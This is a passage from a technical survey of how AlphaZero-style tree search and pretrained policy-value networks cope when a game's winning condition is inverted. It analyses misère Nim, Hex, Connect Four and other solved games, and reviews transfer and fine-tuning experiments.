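The first sum is the expected value of a move drawn from y. KL(P, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/y(a)), which is zero when y equals the prior P and grows as y moves away from P. |A| is the number of legal moves. The search thus roughly maximizes expected value minus a penalty for departing from the old prior, with λ setting the size of the penalty.

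For 30 legal moves and c = 1.25, λ is about 0.11 at 50 simulations and 0.04 at 800. The best y has the form

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α chosen so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose the search knows that a move with a prior of 1% wins, so its value is 1, while every other move is worth 0.5. The formula gives the winning move 78% of the visits at 50 simulations and 92% at 800. Once the value is known, even a very unfavourable prior has little effect.

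Now suppose the search has never tried the move and counts it as lost. Its share at 800 simulations is then 0.08%, which is less than one visit. The move is as good as in the first case, but the formula uses the default value instead of the true one. Old priors therefore do most of their damage by keeping the search from learning a move's value, and much less by outweighing a value it has already found.

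The real visit counts also only approximate the formula at low budgets. Grill and colleagues show that if the averages stay fixed, the error in any move's share is at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). For 30 moves (|A|), this bound is 36% at 50 simulations (N) and 3.5% at 800. They also note that some moves "would require a large simulation budget to be sampled even once", because the rule deterministically picks the move with the highest score.

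The experiments replaced the visit counts with the exact solution in a small version of MuZero. On the Atari game Ms. Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, both programs did worse with 5 simulations per move than with 50, but the modified one was clearly better at 5. Their scores were comparable from about 24 simulations upward. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the exact solution as a training target, which can't help a stale network because it gets no further training. At 50, most of the gain came from drawing moves at random from the exact solution during search. This change can be used with a stale network, and it gives every move with a nonzero prior some chance of being drawn in each simulation.

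### Work that builds on the result

Later researchers have used this result to design new searches, which differ in how long a neglected move would wait for its first visit. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) allocates simulations in proportion to the prior, then computes the optimal shares from the bottom of the tree upward. A move with a prior of 1% gets its first visit after about 100 simulations on average, and a move at 0.1% after about 1,000. Reaching a position that requires two successive 1% moves takes about 10,000, compared with millions under AlphaZero's rule. However, the search doesn't concentrate on lines that turn out well. In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations on each side, it lost to the standard search by an average of 4 discs. With 512 simulations against 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and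 still took far less time, because it evaluates positions in large batches. The method might compare better with the standard search when the network is stale, since both programs in these games had good priors.

Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, gives a method for adding priors to older selection rules and uses it to build rules that explore more where results vary more. The prior still scales the exploration bonus, so a move with a tiny prior can still go untried for a long time. One of his comparison rules, introduced by Grill and colleagues, uses the bonus c · √(P · ln N / (1 + n)). It has firmer theoretical support than AlphaZero's, but ln N grows so slowly that, with c = 1.25 and a gap of 0.5, a move with a 1% prior would not be tried until after nearly nine million simulations. Weichart's new rules did better than their standard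 counterparts on simple slot-machine problems and artificial trees, with both uniform priors and priors that favoured good moves. He did not test priors that favour bad moves, which is the case that matters after a change of goal.

In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) adjust the prior's influence on each move separately. A move's probability stays close to the prior while its estimated value is uncertain, and the search results count for more as visits accumulate. They built this rule into Gumbel AlphaZero, which gives all unsearched moves in a position the same predicted value, and added a network output that predicts a value for each move. In 9×9 Go, the new rule gained about 108 Elo on average without the extra output and 277 with it. When the network was held fixed, the version with both changes was the strongest they tested at every search budget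 in 9×9 Go and chess.

These gains come from relying on the network where the search has little evidence, which is sensible when the network learned the game being played. A stale network would supply old priors and move values for the moves the search has not examined. The method's measure of uncertainty would not correct this, because it treats errors as random noise around the right value, and a change of goal makes them systematic.

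### Weakening the prior without retraining

The simplest remedy is to flatten the priors. Leela has a setting for this, the policy temperature T, which raises each prior to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A forum thread, *Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, recommends a value above 1 even for ordinary play. For example, a position might have 30 legal moves, with a prior of 90% on the favourite, 0.1% on the move that the new goal needs, and the rest shared equally among the other 28. With T = 2, the favourite's prior falls to 36% and the needed move's prior rises to 1.2%, so the search first tries the needed move after about 1,000 simulations instead of about 43,000.

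The cost is depth. If simulations simply followed the priors, and every position had the same priors, a typical line would reach a depth of about

ln N / H, where H = −Σ P(a) · ln P(a)

H measures how widely the priors are spread. In the example it rises from 0.66 to 2.81, so with 800 simulations the typical depth drops from about ten half-moves to between two and three. AlphaZero's search would lose less depth, because it soon uses the average values of moves to narrow its focus to a few of them again. But a shallower tree usually reaches fewer finished games, so a flatter prior can make the new goal easier to find within a few moves and harder to find further ahead.

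Doubling c also cuts the wait to a quarter. But because the bonus is proportional to the prior, most of the added exploration goes to moves with high old priors. Adding random noise to the priors spreads exploration more evenly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of Leela's network, notes that Leela does this during training, but only at the root of the tree. If noise made up a quarter of the total prior and were spread evenly over 30 moves, a move's prior of 0.1% would rise to about 0.9%, and its wait would fall to about 1,700 simulations. The opponent's replies and all later moves would keep their old priors.

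If the search must visit every legal move once, first visits no longer depend on the prior. In chess, doing this at the root takes about 30 of 800 simulations and finds any immediate win. Doing the same after each of those moves would need another 900 simulations. The program can instead use only the rules to check, whenever the search adds a position, whether any legal move ends the game. This takes less compute because it needs no network evaluation. It would catch both the overlooked king step and the overlooked reply, but not a plan of two quiet moves.

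Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, tested some of these ideas with a stale network. They trained an agent to cross an 8×8 maze from one corner to the opposite one through gaps in two walls, then moved the gaps without retraining the network. Dropping the prior from the selection rule helped in some of the new mazes but still performed far worse than their own method. When both gaps moved to the opposite side, making the old route completely wrong, standard AlphaZero search did poorly even with fairly large search budgets.

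In the changed mazes, the standard searches did best with the exploration constant c at 0 or 0.1. Tamassia and Böhmer argue that wide exploration keeps the tree shallow and that a few visits are not enough to correct a wrong value. Their method sets c to zero, keeps the tree from one move to the next and forbids lines that return to an earlier square. It performed close to the optimum even with small budgets, but without the ban on loops its score fell to almost zero in the reversed mazes.

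The result carries over to board games only in part. The goal stayed the same and only the route to it changed, there was no opponent, and each square offered four moves. The search used there also tries every move in a position once before it applies the selection rule. With c = 0 and untried moves counted as lost, AlphaZero's search would have no such safeguard and would keep selecting the first move it tried as long as that move's average stayed above zero.

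A programmer who knows which moves the new goal needs can write them into the priors directly. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) describes experiments in Gomoku (five in a row) and Go with a hand-made root prior that favoured forced defensive moves. Networks trained with this prior but tested without help from the search made the required defence in 26.3% of cases in Gomoku and 33.8% in Go. Switching the prior back on raised the rate to nearly 100%. The goal was still to win, so the experiments show only that root priors can control whether these defensive moves are played, whatever the network has learned. In king-to-centre chess, a programmer could raise the prior of every king step toward the middle. In inverted chess, it is much harder to know in advance which moves' priors to raise.

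## Solved games: how far correct play moves when the score is inverted

A stale network does harm only where its old values or priors are wrong for the new goal. Nobody can list those positions in chess or Go, because nobody knows perfect play under either rule. Some simpler games are solved, meaning that the result of best play is known. Comparing correct play in these games under the ordinary and inverted rules shows that the size of the change varies widely.

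### Nim: almost nothing changes until the end

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and in the ordinary game whoever takes the last counter wins. Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, proved a rule for perfect play. A position is safe to leave for the opponent if, when the heap sizes are written in binary one under the other, every column has an even number of 1s.

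For example, heaps of 9, 5 and 12 are safe (1001, 0101 and 1100). If the opponent takes 2 from the first heap, leaving 7, 5 and 12, the right reply is to cut the 12 to 2, which makes every column even again. Every move from a safe position leaves an unsafe one, and a player facing an unsafe position can always make it safe again. So the player who first leaves a safe position can keep doing so and take the last counter.

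In misère Nim, whoever takes the last counter loses. Bouton's rule for which positions are safe to leave is the same as in ordinary Nim as long as some heap has two or more counters. Once every remaining heap is a single counter, it is safe to leave an odd number of heaps, rather than an even number as in the ordinary game.

Correct play differs between the two rules only when exactly one heap has two or more counters. The player to move can then win under either rule by reducing that heap to 0 or 1. The winning choice leaves an even number of single counters in the ordinary game and an odd number in the misère game. With heaps of 3, 1 and 1, the winning move in the ordinary game is to remove the 3, after which the opponent takes one of the two remaining counters and the winner takes the other. In the misère game, the winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1, which leaves three single counters,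 and the opponent has to take the last one.

Bouton's rule makes it possible to count how many positions change. Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on the boards below in *Impartial Games*, which is also the source of the position totals.

| Heaps at the start | Positions | Value reversed | Winning move changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 31 (0.8%) | 320 (8.3%) |
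| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | 63 (0.1%) | 960 (2.1%) |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | 127 (0.02%) | 2,688 (0.4%) |

A network that had learned ordinary Nim perfectly would therefore have almost all its values right for misère Nim. But every game on these boards reaches a position where the winning move changes. Each move alters only one heap, so at some point exactly one large heap must remain. Without search, a program using this network would play misère Nim perfectly up to that point and then, if it was its turn, choose a losing move.

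A shallow search fixes this. From heaps of 3, 1 and 1, a search four half-moves deep is enough to show that removing the 3 loses and reducing it to 1 wins. Searching five half-moves deep, the length of the longest possible game, also shows that reducing the 3 to 2 loses. The whole tree has only 74 unfinished positions, counting each order of moves separately. The bound in the theory section implies that at least 90% of the results in an 800-simulation search would be new scores.

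The old priors can still mislead the search, even in so small a tree. Suppose the program considers reducing the 3 to 2. The correct misère reply is to reduce the 2 to 1, but the old priors favour removing it entirely, which now loses. Until the search tries the correct reply, reducing the 3 to 2 looks like a win. Taking either single counter also looks like a win, for the same reason. If the correct reply has a prior of 0.1%, AlphaZero's rule first tries it after roughly a thousand visits to that position. A search that checks every move near the end of the game, or one that backs up proven results, would avoid the problem. With either kind of search, changing the terminal reward would be almost enough to switch a perfect Nim network to misère play on boards of this size.

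Search can fix the error because it lies close to the end of the game. But Zhou and Riis describe a board with one heap of 2 and many single counters, such as 100. The ordinary winner removes the 2 and the misère winner reduces it to 1, and the game then lasts another 100 or 101 moves. An ordinary search can't look that far ahead, because it treats taking each single counter as a different move and the number of possible orders is astronomical. The correct moves under the two rules differ as before, but the program would have no practical way to discover this.

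### When flipping the sign gives the right value

Flipping every value from v to −v is no substitute for retraining, and in Nim it would make nearly every value wrong. On the five-heap board, the values of a perfect normal-play network are already right for misère play in 3,808 of the 3,839 unfinished positions, and the flipped values are right only in the other 31.

Four tiny positions show every possible combination. The results are for the player to move.

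| Heaps | Ordinary Nim | Misère Nim | Correct misère value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | loss | −v |
| 1, 1 | loss | win | −v |
| 2 | win | win | v |
| 2, 2 | loss | loss | v |

The survey *Restricted developments in partizan misère game theory* (2016) reports a general theorem that, for any pair of outcomes, some game has the first under normal play and the second under misère play. The winner under normal play therefore doesn't determine the winner under misère play, so no formula that takes only v as input can be right for every position.

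In Hex, how far correct play moves when the score is inverted depends on the size of the board. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and the other tries to connect the left edge to the right. A full board always contains a connecting chain for one side, so there are no draws.

The first player wins ordinary Hex on every N×N board. *Who Wins Misère Hex?*, by Lagarias and Sleator, recounts the proof, which is credited to John Nash. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if moving second. The extra stone can only help, so the first player would win too, which is a contradiction. The proof does not give a winning strategy.

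In misère Hex, whoever completes their own chain loses, so it is no longer obvious whether an extra stone helps. Lagarias and Sleator prove that on an N×N board the first player wins when N is even and the second when N is odd, and that the losing player can always prolong the game until the board is full.

Their proof also borrows the opponent's strategy. Call the player with a winning strategy P and the other player Q, and suppose P's strategy always won with at least one cell still empty. If Q moves first, Q can place a stone, pretend that its cell is empty, and follow the mirror image of P's strategy. If the strategy later calls for that cell, Q plays elsewhere and ignores the new stone instead. In the imagined game, P eventually completes a chain and loses. The same chain is on the real board, because an extra Q stone cannot break it. Q would therefore win, which contradicts P having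 a winning strategy. A similar argument covers the case where Q moves second.

The even–odd rule follows from which player fills the last cell. If the loser holds out until the board is full, the player who fills that cell completes a chain and loses. That is the second player on a 10×10 board, which has 100 cells, and the first player on an 11×11 board, which has 121.

| Empty board | Ordinary value for the first player | Flipped value | Correct misère value |
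|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 11×11 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The flipped value is −1 on either board because it is calculated for players who still try to connect. In misère play, whether the first player can avoid connecting depends on how many cells the board has. The ordinary value is +1 for both boards, so it can't be used to tell them apart. An experimenter who tested only the empty 11×11 board could easily conclude that flipping the sign works.

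On the 2×2 board, every pair of cells touches except the two at the sharp corners of the diamond. The first player wins the misère game by starting in a sharp corner. After any reply, the first player can take a cell that does not complete a chain, and the second player must then fill the last cell and complete one. Lagarias and Sleator note that Ron Evans proved in 1974 that the same opening wins on every even board. In ordinary Hex, a sharp corner is one of the worst places to start, so a stale network would probably give this opening a very small prior.

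### Correct moves can change even when the flipped value is right

Connect Four is a first-player win under the ordinary rule. Steele and Larremore (2024), in *Misère Connect Four is Solved*, proved that the second player wins when four in a row loses. Negating the ordinary game's value therefore gives the correct result for the empty board, but it doesn't help much with choosing moves.

The second player's winning strategy is to drop each piece on top of the piece the opponent has just played. The board is six rows high, so there is always room. The first player therefore plays only in odd-numbered rows, and the second player only in even-numbered ones. Neither side can make a vertical or diagonal line, which would need both odd and even rows. The second player can't make a horizontal line first, since each of their pieces lies directly above one of the opponent's. The first player can delay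 by leaving one column empty, but after 36 moves the other six are full. Move 37 has to go in the empty column, where it completes four in a row on the bottom.

A perfect player of ordinary Connect Four has no reason to follow this strategy. Steele and Larremore observe that good misère play often uses moves that would be poor in the ordinary game, so a player cannot simply reverse familiar tactics. The defeat can come as late as move 37, so a search from the opening would reach few of the finished games that show why the strategy works. But a player has at most seven legal moves per turn, so the priors should leave fewer moves unexplored than they do in chess.

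Noughts and crosses is a draw under both rules, so the empty board has value 0 with or without the sign flip, but correct play changes. *Tic-tac-toe, the other way around!* (2014), an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, gives a strategy with which the first player never loses the misère game. X starts in the centre and then always takes the square directly opposite O's last move. For X to complete a line that misses the centre, O must already have completed the opposite line and lost. X can't complete a line through the centre, because O holds one of its two ends.

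Suppose O takes the top-left corner and X replies in the bottom-right. If O then takes the top-middle, X must block at the top-right in the ordinary game or lose on the next move. The misère strategy plays the bottom-middle and leaves O's row open, because O would now lose by completing it. A stale network would put nearly all its prior on the block. The game is small enough that a search of a few thousand simulations from this position could still examine every continuation and correct the error.

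### Why misère games are usually harder to analyse

For most games, no simple rule describes how correct play changes. Mathematicians have had the most success with impartial games, in which both players always have the same legal moves. In the 1930s, Sprague and Grundy independently worked out a complete theory of ordinary play for these games, which reduces any position to a single Nim heap, as Plambeck and Siegel recount in *Misere quotients for impartial games*. When a game splits into independent parts, a player can find each part's heap size separately and combine them with Bouton's rule.

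In misère play, adding a part that is lost for the player to move can change who wins, which never happens in ordinary play. In misère Nim, for example, a single counter is a loss for the player to move, and so is a pair of heaps of 2. When the two are combined, the player to move wins by taking the single counter and leaving the pair.

Siegel (2019) recalls in *The Structure and Classification of Misère Quotients* that John Conway showed misère play to be "often frighteningly complicated". In *Misère Games and Misère Quotients*, Siegel dates the next major advance to 2004, when Thane Plambeck recovered a workable theory by treating limited families of games separately.

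Inverting the score can also make the computation harder. Steele and Larremore cite results showing that a checkers program can find an immediate win in time proportional to the number of pieces. In the misère version, finding a move that loses all one's pieces at once is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on large boards. The inverted game can also be easier to solve. Chess is unsolved, but a losing version with compulsory captures is a proven win for the first player.

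Inverting the score can make a game much harder to analyze while barely changing its correct play. Misère Nim has a more complicated theory than ordinary Nim, yet nearly all its correct moves are the same. The difficulty matters for retargeting mostly because an experimenter will rarely have a formula to predict where the old network will make mistakes, and will have to solve the new game by computer or measure the play directly.

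### Real networks make errors before the goal changes

The comparisons so far assume that the old network is perfect at the original game. Trained networks are often far from perfect even at that game, which makes it harder to tell whether a failure is due to the new goal.

Zhou and Riis measured how often their value network correctly predicted the winner in ordinary Nim. After 500 rounds of training, it was right in about 90% of positions with five heaps and just over 60% with six. With seven heaps it stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. So even with five heaps, the smallest board, the network misjudged about 10% of positions in ordinary Nim, whereas inverting the rule would reverse only 0.8% of the correct values. If the seven-heap program failed at misère Nim, the failure could hardly be attributed to training on the ordinary goal, because the network had not learned to predict who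 wins ordinary Nim.

More search did not reliably correct these errors. In one ordinary position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move takes 7 from the last heap, but the network put 97.4% of its prior on taking 8. After more than four million simulations, the winning move had received about nine visits, or 0.00021% of the total. In a six-heap position where the prior favored the wrong move less strongly, the winning move's share of visits rose from 0.29% after 1,024 simulations to 54% after 65,536 and 99% after four million.

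Zhou and Riis attribute the network's difficulty to the binary columns. Finding whether a column has an odd or even number of 1s requires checking every heap, and changing a single digit reverses the answer. Neural networks learn such functions badly, especially from self-play games, whose results are often wrong early in training. Two control experiments support this explanation. When lookup tables replaced the network on the five-heap board, the policy was about twice as accurate. When each player could take only from their own heaps, which removes the need for binary arithmetic, the network found the best strategy within ten rounds of training.

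The problem also occurs in games where the program plays well. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses until it played optimally with search, then checked its value output on every legal position. About 4% of positions had a very large error, such as a confident prediction of a loss in a won position. The errors were worst in positions that training had rarely or never visited. In some positions the policy output favoured a winning move while the value output predicted a loss, but search hid these contradictions during normal play.

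Grupen and colleagues looked for inaccurate values in larger games by making the program play the move its own search ranked lowest. In 100,000 games of Connect Four, they found 52,768 different endgame positions with large errors. The average squared error was 2.36, or a typical error of about 1.5 on a scale from −1 to +1. A search for an inverted goal would also tend to leave the positions that ordinary self-play covers. It would then rely on values that poorly estimate even the original result, so its errors would come partly from the change of goal and partly from a lack of training on those positions. Comparing the program's play with perfect play under both rules, in the same positions, would help to separate the two causes.

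In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) compared an AlphaZero program's moves with those of an exact solver in Connect Four and Chomp, under the original rules but not the inverted ones. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. The comparison covered 60 complete games for each board and a smaller sample of positions reached by random moves.

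| Game | Best moves in complete games | Best moves in sampled positions |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 40.0% |

Each of the 180 games contained at least one mistake. The samples contain only 34 to 56 positions each, so the figures in the second column are rough. They are lower in all three cases, as one would expect if the network is weaker away from its usual lines. The Connect Four solver ranks faster wins higher, so some of the moves counted as misses there may have been slower wins.

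Adding the solver's moves as an extra training target raised the match to 100% in complete games of 10×11 Chomp and to 84.9% in Connect Four. This suggests that self-play gave the network a poor training signal for Chomp. It also makes it less likely that the network was unable to represent good play, though the improved version still missed 17% of the best moves on sampled 10×11 positions.

Inverted Chomp would be trivial, because the first player could win immediately by taking the top-left square, which removes the whole board. A network trained on ordinary Chomp would give that move a prior close to zero, since it loses immediately there, and the network's value estimates would be useless. But a program that checked each legal move for an immediate win would play the inverted game perfectly.

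## Transfer experiments: old networks under new winning conditions

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) moved networks to rules they had not trained on, including from Hex to misère Hex and back. This is the most direct test of using a new terminal reward with a network trained under the old one. In the transfer to misère Hex, the search scores finished games by the misère rule, but the priors and leaf values still come from a network trained on ordinary Hex.

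The experiments used Ludii, software with descriptions of more than 500 board games, and Polygames, an open-source training program similar to AlphaZero. An AlphaZero network normally works on only one board size. The networks used here apply the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board and pool the results into one value, so a network trained on a 9×9 board can also play on a 19×19 one. The networks are small, with about 222,000 weights in the Hex versions.

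Soemers and colleagues trained a separate network for each version of each game. Training took 20 hours on 8 graphics processors and 80 processor cores, with 400 simulations per move in self-play. Each network then played 300 games of every other version of its game against the network trained on that version. The transferred network had no training on the new version, a setup researchers call zero-shot transfer. Both sides searched with 800 simulations per move.

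### Hex and misère Hex

Each row of the table is a visiting network, and each column is the version it played. Each entry is the visiting network's percentage of wins against the specialist, rounded to a whole number. A 0 means it won no games.

| Trained on | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 19×19 | 11×11 misère |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | – | 38 | 15 | 77 | 92 | 0 |
| 9×9 | 22 | – | 56 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
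| 11×11 | 20 | 30 | – | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 13×13 | 5 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 | 0 |
| 19×19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 11×11 misère | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

All five ordinary networks lost every game of misère Hex, and the misère network lost every game of ordinary Hex at all five sizes. A pairing with no wins in 300 games is unlikely to have a true win rate above about 1%.

Changing only the board size reduced performance much less. The 9×9 network won 56.33% of games against the 11×11 specialist on the 11×11 board. Networks generally did better when moved to a larger board than to a smaller one. Soemers and colleagues point out that games on small boards are shorter and faster to compute, so a network completes more training in 20 hours.

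The large-board specialists were therefore weak opponents. The 19×19 specialist lost at least 91% of its games against every other ordinary network. The ordinary 11×11 network won all 300 games against it, and the misère 11×11 network won none. The same happened on the 13×13 board. The two 11×11 networks had the same design and training time, and differed only in the goal they had trained for. This comparison is the clearest evidence that training for the opposite goal caused the misère network's failure, since the ordinary network still won after moving to a larger board.

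On the 19×19 board, networks trained on Diagonal Hex did better than the misère network, although their game is less closely related to ordinary Hex. In Diagonal Hex, only cells that lie diagonally from each other count as connected. Five of these networks, trained at different board sizes, won between 9% and 28% of their ordinary Hex games against the 19×19 specialist. So against a weak opponent, learning a different kind of connection was less harmful than learning to avoid connecting. The specialists at the four smaller sizes beat all the Diagonal Hex networks in every game, so this comparison is possible only at 19×19.

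The theory of old leaf values predicts poor play in misère Hex at this search budget. The losing player can prolong the game until all 121 cells are full, so 800 simulations from an early position will reach few finished games, if any. New scores can outweigh the old values only near the end. With five empty cells left, there are at most 206 unfinished positions, counting each order of moves separately, so at least 74% of the results in an 800-simulation search must be new scores. With six empty cells, there can be 1,237 unfinished positions, so this bound no longer guarantees any new scores. A selective search will often get a larger share of new scores than the bound guarantees. But the program may have already played fifty moves toward a position in which it cannot avoid completing a chain before the search finds that completing one loses.

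### Changes of line length and board shape

Soemers and colleagues also tested a milder change of winning condition in Broken Line, a game in which players try to make a diagonal line of a given length. The results ranged from 0% to about 50%:

| Trained on | Played | Score against the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| lines of 5, square board | lines of 6, square board | 49.67% |
| lines of 6, square board | lines of 5, square board | 47.17% |
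| lines of 4, hexagonal board | lines of 3, hexagonal board | 19.33% |
| lines of 3, hexagonal board | lines of 4, hexagonal board | 5.67% |
| either length, one board shape | either length, the other board shape | 0–7% |

The two scores near 50% may mostly reflect drawn games rather than almost perfect transfer. One of the other Broken Line scores is 0.17%, which is half a game out of 300, so a draw evidently counts as half a win. After further training, every visiting network on the square boards scored between 49.83% and 50.00%. Independent wins and losses would vary much more, so either most games were draws or the same side nearly always won. A network that had learned to block diagonal lines could draw without knowing how long a winning line has to be.

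The hexagonal results are more informative because the scores are further from 50%. A network trained to make lines of four won some games that required only three, but a network trained to make lines of three rarely won games that required four. This fits the idea that a small change in the winning condition does less harm than inverting it, though the specialists for the two line lengths also differed in strength.

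Low scores also occurred where the winning condition stayed the same. In both Squava and Yavalath, four in a row wins and three in a row loses, but Squava uses a square board and Yavalath a hexagonal one. The Squava network scored 2.00% at Yavalath, and the Yavalath network scored 1.67% at Squava. In Breakthrough, where a player wins by getting a piece across the board, networks transferred from a square board to a hexagonal one scored at most 2.67%. A score near zero therefore doesn't by itself indicate a conflict between goals. The case for such a conflict in Hex depends on the comparison between the two 11×11 networks.

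### Twenty more hours of training

Soemers and colleagues next fine-tuned each visiting network, training it for another 20 hours on its new game. In one version, the network started with all its old weights. In the other, they kept the earlier layers but reset the final ones, which turn the network's internal features into priors and a value. The table gives the percentage of wins against the misère specialist.

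| Network trained on | No further training | 20 more hours, all weights kept | 20 more hours, final layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 Hex | 0.00 | 56.67 | 87.33 |
| 9×9 Hex | 0.00 | 93.67 | 96.33 |
| 11×11 Hex | 0.00 | 98.33 | 93.00 |
| 13×13 Hex | 0.00 | 57.33 | 73.33 |
| 19×19 Hex | 0.00 | 3.33 | 0.67 |

The 11×11 network went from losing every game to winning 98.33%. Much of what it had learned about Hex was apparently useful in the misère version, even though its original outputs made it lose. Both games depend on which stones connect and which groups an opponent can cut off. Detecting a nearly complete chain helps in either game, but a network trained on ordinary Hex gives that chain a high value, while one trained on misère Hex should give it a low value.

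The results with reset layers support this explanation. The reset erased the old network's move preferences and value estimates, yet the 9×9 and 11×11 versions still won more than 90% of their games after training. Their advantage must therefore have come largely from the earlier layers or something else the reset left in place.

Fine-tuning can also correct values faster than search can. Search averages a few new terminal scores with many old leaf values, but during training every target for the value output is a misère result from the start. The priors take longer to correct because the early searches still use the old values.

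The fine-tuned networks trained for 40 hours in total, 20 on each game, while the specialist trained for only 20, so some of the 98.33% could come from the extra training. A specialist trained on misère Hex for 40 hours would have been a fairer comparison.

The Diagonal Hex networks provide a partial check, because they also trained for 20 hours on their own game and then 20 hours on misère Hex. The best of the five won 53.33% of its games against the misère specialist, and the 11×11 network won 23.00%. Networks that started from ordinary Hex at 9×9 or 11×11 did much better with the same training time.

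A second set of Diagonal Hex results shows how much such scores can vary. Soemers and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning after matching the number of channels in the networks' hidden layers. But the Hex and Diagonal Hex networks already had the same number of weights, so the second set seems to be a repeat of the first. The 7×7 Diagonal Hex network scored 48.67% at misère Hex in the first set and 8.67% in the second, while the 11×11 network's score changed only from 23.00% to 20.67%. If chance differences between training runs can be as large as 40 points, the 7×7 Hex network's rise from 56.67% to 87.33% after the reset is weak evidence that its old outputs had been lowering its score. The gap between ordinary and Diagonal Hex is harder to attribute to chance, since none of the ten Diagonal Hex runs scored above 53.33%.

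Even ordinary Hex was not always a good starting point for misère Hex, and the 19×19 network won only 3.33% of games after fine-tuning. Its weakness at ordinary Hex may have left it with few useful features to carry over, but weakness alone doesn't explain the failure. When Soemers and colleagues fine-tuned it on smaller ordinary boards, it roughly matched the 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11 specialists and beat the 13×13 specialist in 82.33% of games.

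Fine-tuning in the other direction helped less. After 20 hours on 11×11 ordinary Hex, the misère network won 45.33% against the 11×11 specialist, so its earlier training had given it no visible advantage. On 19×19, it won only 21.67% against the specialist that all the other fine-tuned Hex networks beat every time. With its final layers reset, it won 84.00%. This suggests the old outputs can interfere with new training, though again the difference may partly reflect variation between runs.

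### What the Hex result leaves open

The stale networks lost every game to the misère specialist, even though it did not play perfectly. The fine-tuned 9×9 and 11×11 networks each beat it in more than 90% of games. But the specialist had learned the right goal and played toward it from the first move.

The win rate cannot show whether the search responded to the new goal. Suppose an old network builds a strong chain during the first hundred moves, then avoids completing it for as long as another legal move exists. The new score has clearly changed its play, but it may still run out of safe cells and lose. A program that ignored the new score would complete the chain earlier and also lose, and the table would list both results as 0.00%.

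The experiments also lack a comparison with a search that has no network. If a plain search with 800 simulations also lost every game to the misère specialist, the old network might be doing no harm. If the plain search won 20%, the old network would be worse than none. Elsewhere in their study, Soemers and colleagues compared network designs by playing trained networks, at 40 simulations per move, against plain search at 800. Those matches used the games' usual rules and did not include misère Hex.

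All the transfer matches used the same budget of 800 simulations, so they cannot show whether the old network's influence weakens as the search grows. The priors and leaf values also always came from the same network, so the losses could be due to old values that made bad positions look good, old priors that kept good moves out of the search, or both.

The experiments used only one misère board size, and the main comparison used only one trained network for each version. On an 11×11 board, inverting the rule also changes which player wins with perfect play. An even-sized board, on which the first player wins both games, would let researchers separate errors about who is winning from errors about how to play. Training several networks for each version would show how much the results depend on chance.

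### Later work on changed games

Two years later, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2023) published a longer, peer-reviewed version of the study, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*. It presents their method as a simple baseline for moving networks between any two games that Ludii can describe. Ludii contained more than 1,000 games by then. In a short summary under the same title, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2024) report 150 pairs of game versions, each tested in both directions, and treat changes of winning condition as a separate group. They write that any zero-shot win rate well above 0% could count as some degree of success, a modest standard that Misère Hex does not meet.

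*AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2024) trained one network on Connect Four, Gomoku and Othello together, with a label for the game as part of the input. The network performs about as well as networks trained on one game each, or better. Fine-tuning from small boards also sped up learning. A similar label could indicate whether the ordinary or the misère rule applies, but the network would have to train under both rules first, so this would not be retargeting.

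Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained a new network from scratch for each of nine changes to the rules of chess. One of them counts stalemate as a win for the player who forces it, instead of a draw, which changes the terminal reward but not how any piece moves. At one second per move, White's average score was 53.0% under this rule and 51.8% in ordinary chess. At one minute per move, the figures were 51.1% and 50.8%.

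These networks played against themselves, so their results describe the new game, not how an old network behaves in it. They would be useful specialist opponents for testing a mild change in the winning condition. An ordinary chess network should still evaluate most positions well when stalemate wins, and its errors should mostly be in endgames where one side has a small material advantage. If it scored close to 50% against the stalemate specialist, the contrast with misère Hex would support the view that the kind of change matters as much as the network being outdated.

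Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, kept the old knowledge out of the search tree. Their tasks included balancing a pole on a cart after gravity or the cart's mass changed, and crossing a frozen lake after the ice became more slippery. Their program runs a search with an up-to-date model of the task and random playouts, then picks the move with the highest value of

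w · Q_old + (1 − w) · G

Here Q_old is a move's value from the old training, G is the average result of the new search, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula resembles the mixture in AlphaZero's averages, but the designer sets w directly instead of letting the terminal share determine it. Pettet and colleagues report that, with limited time per decision, their method did better than plain search, AlphaZero and a network used without search.

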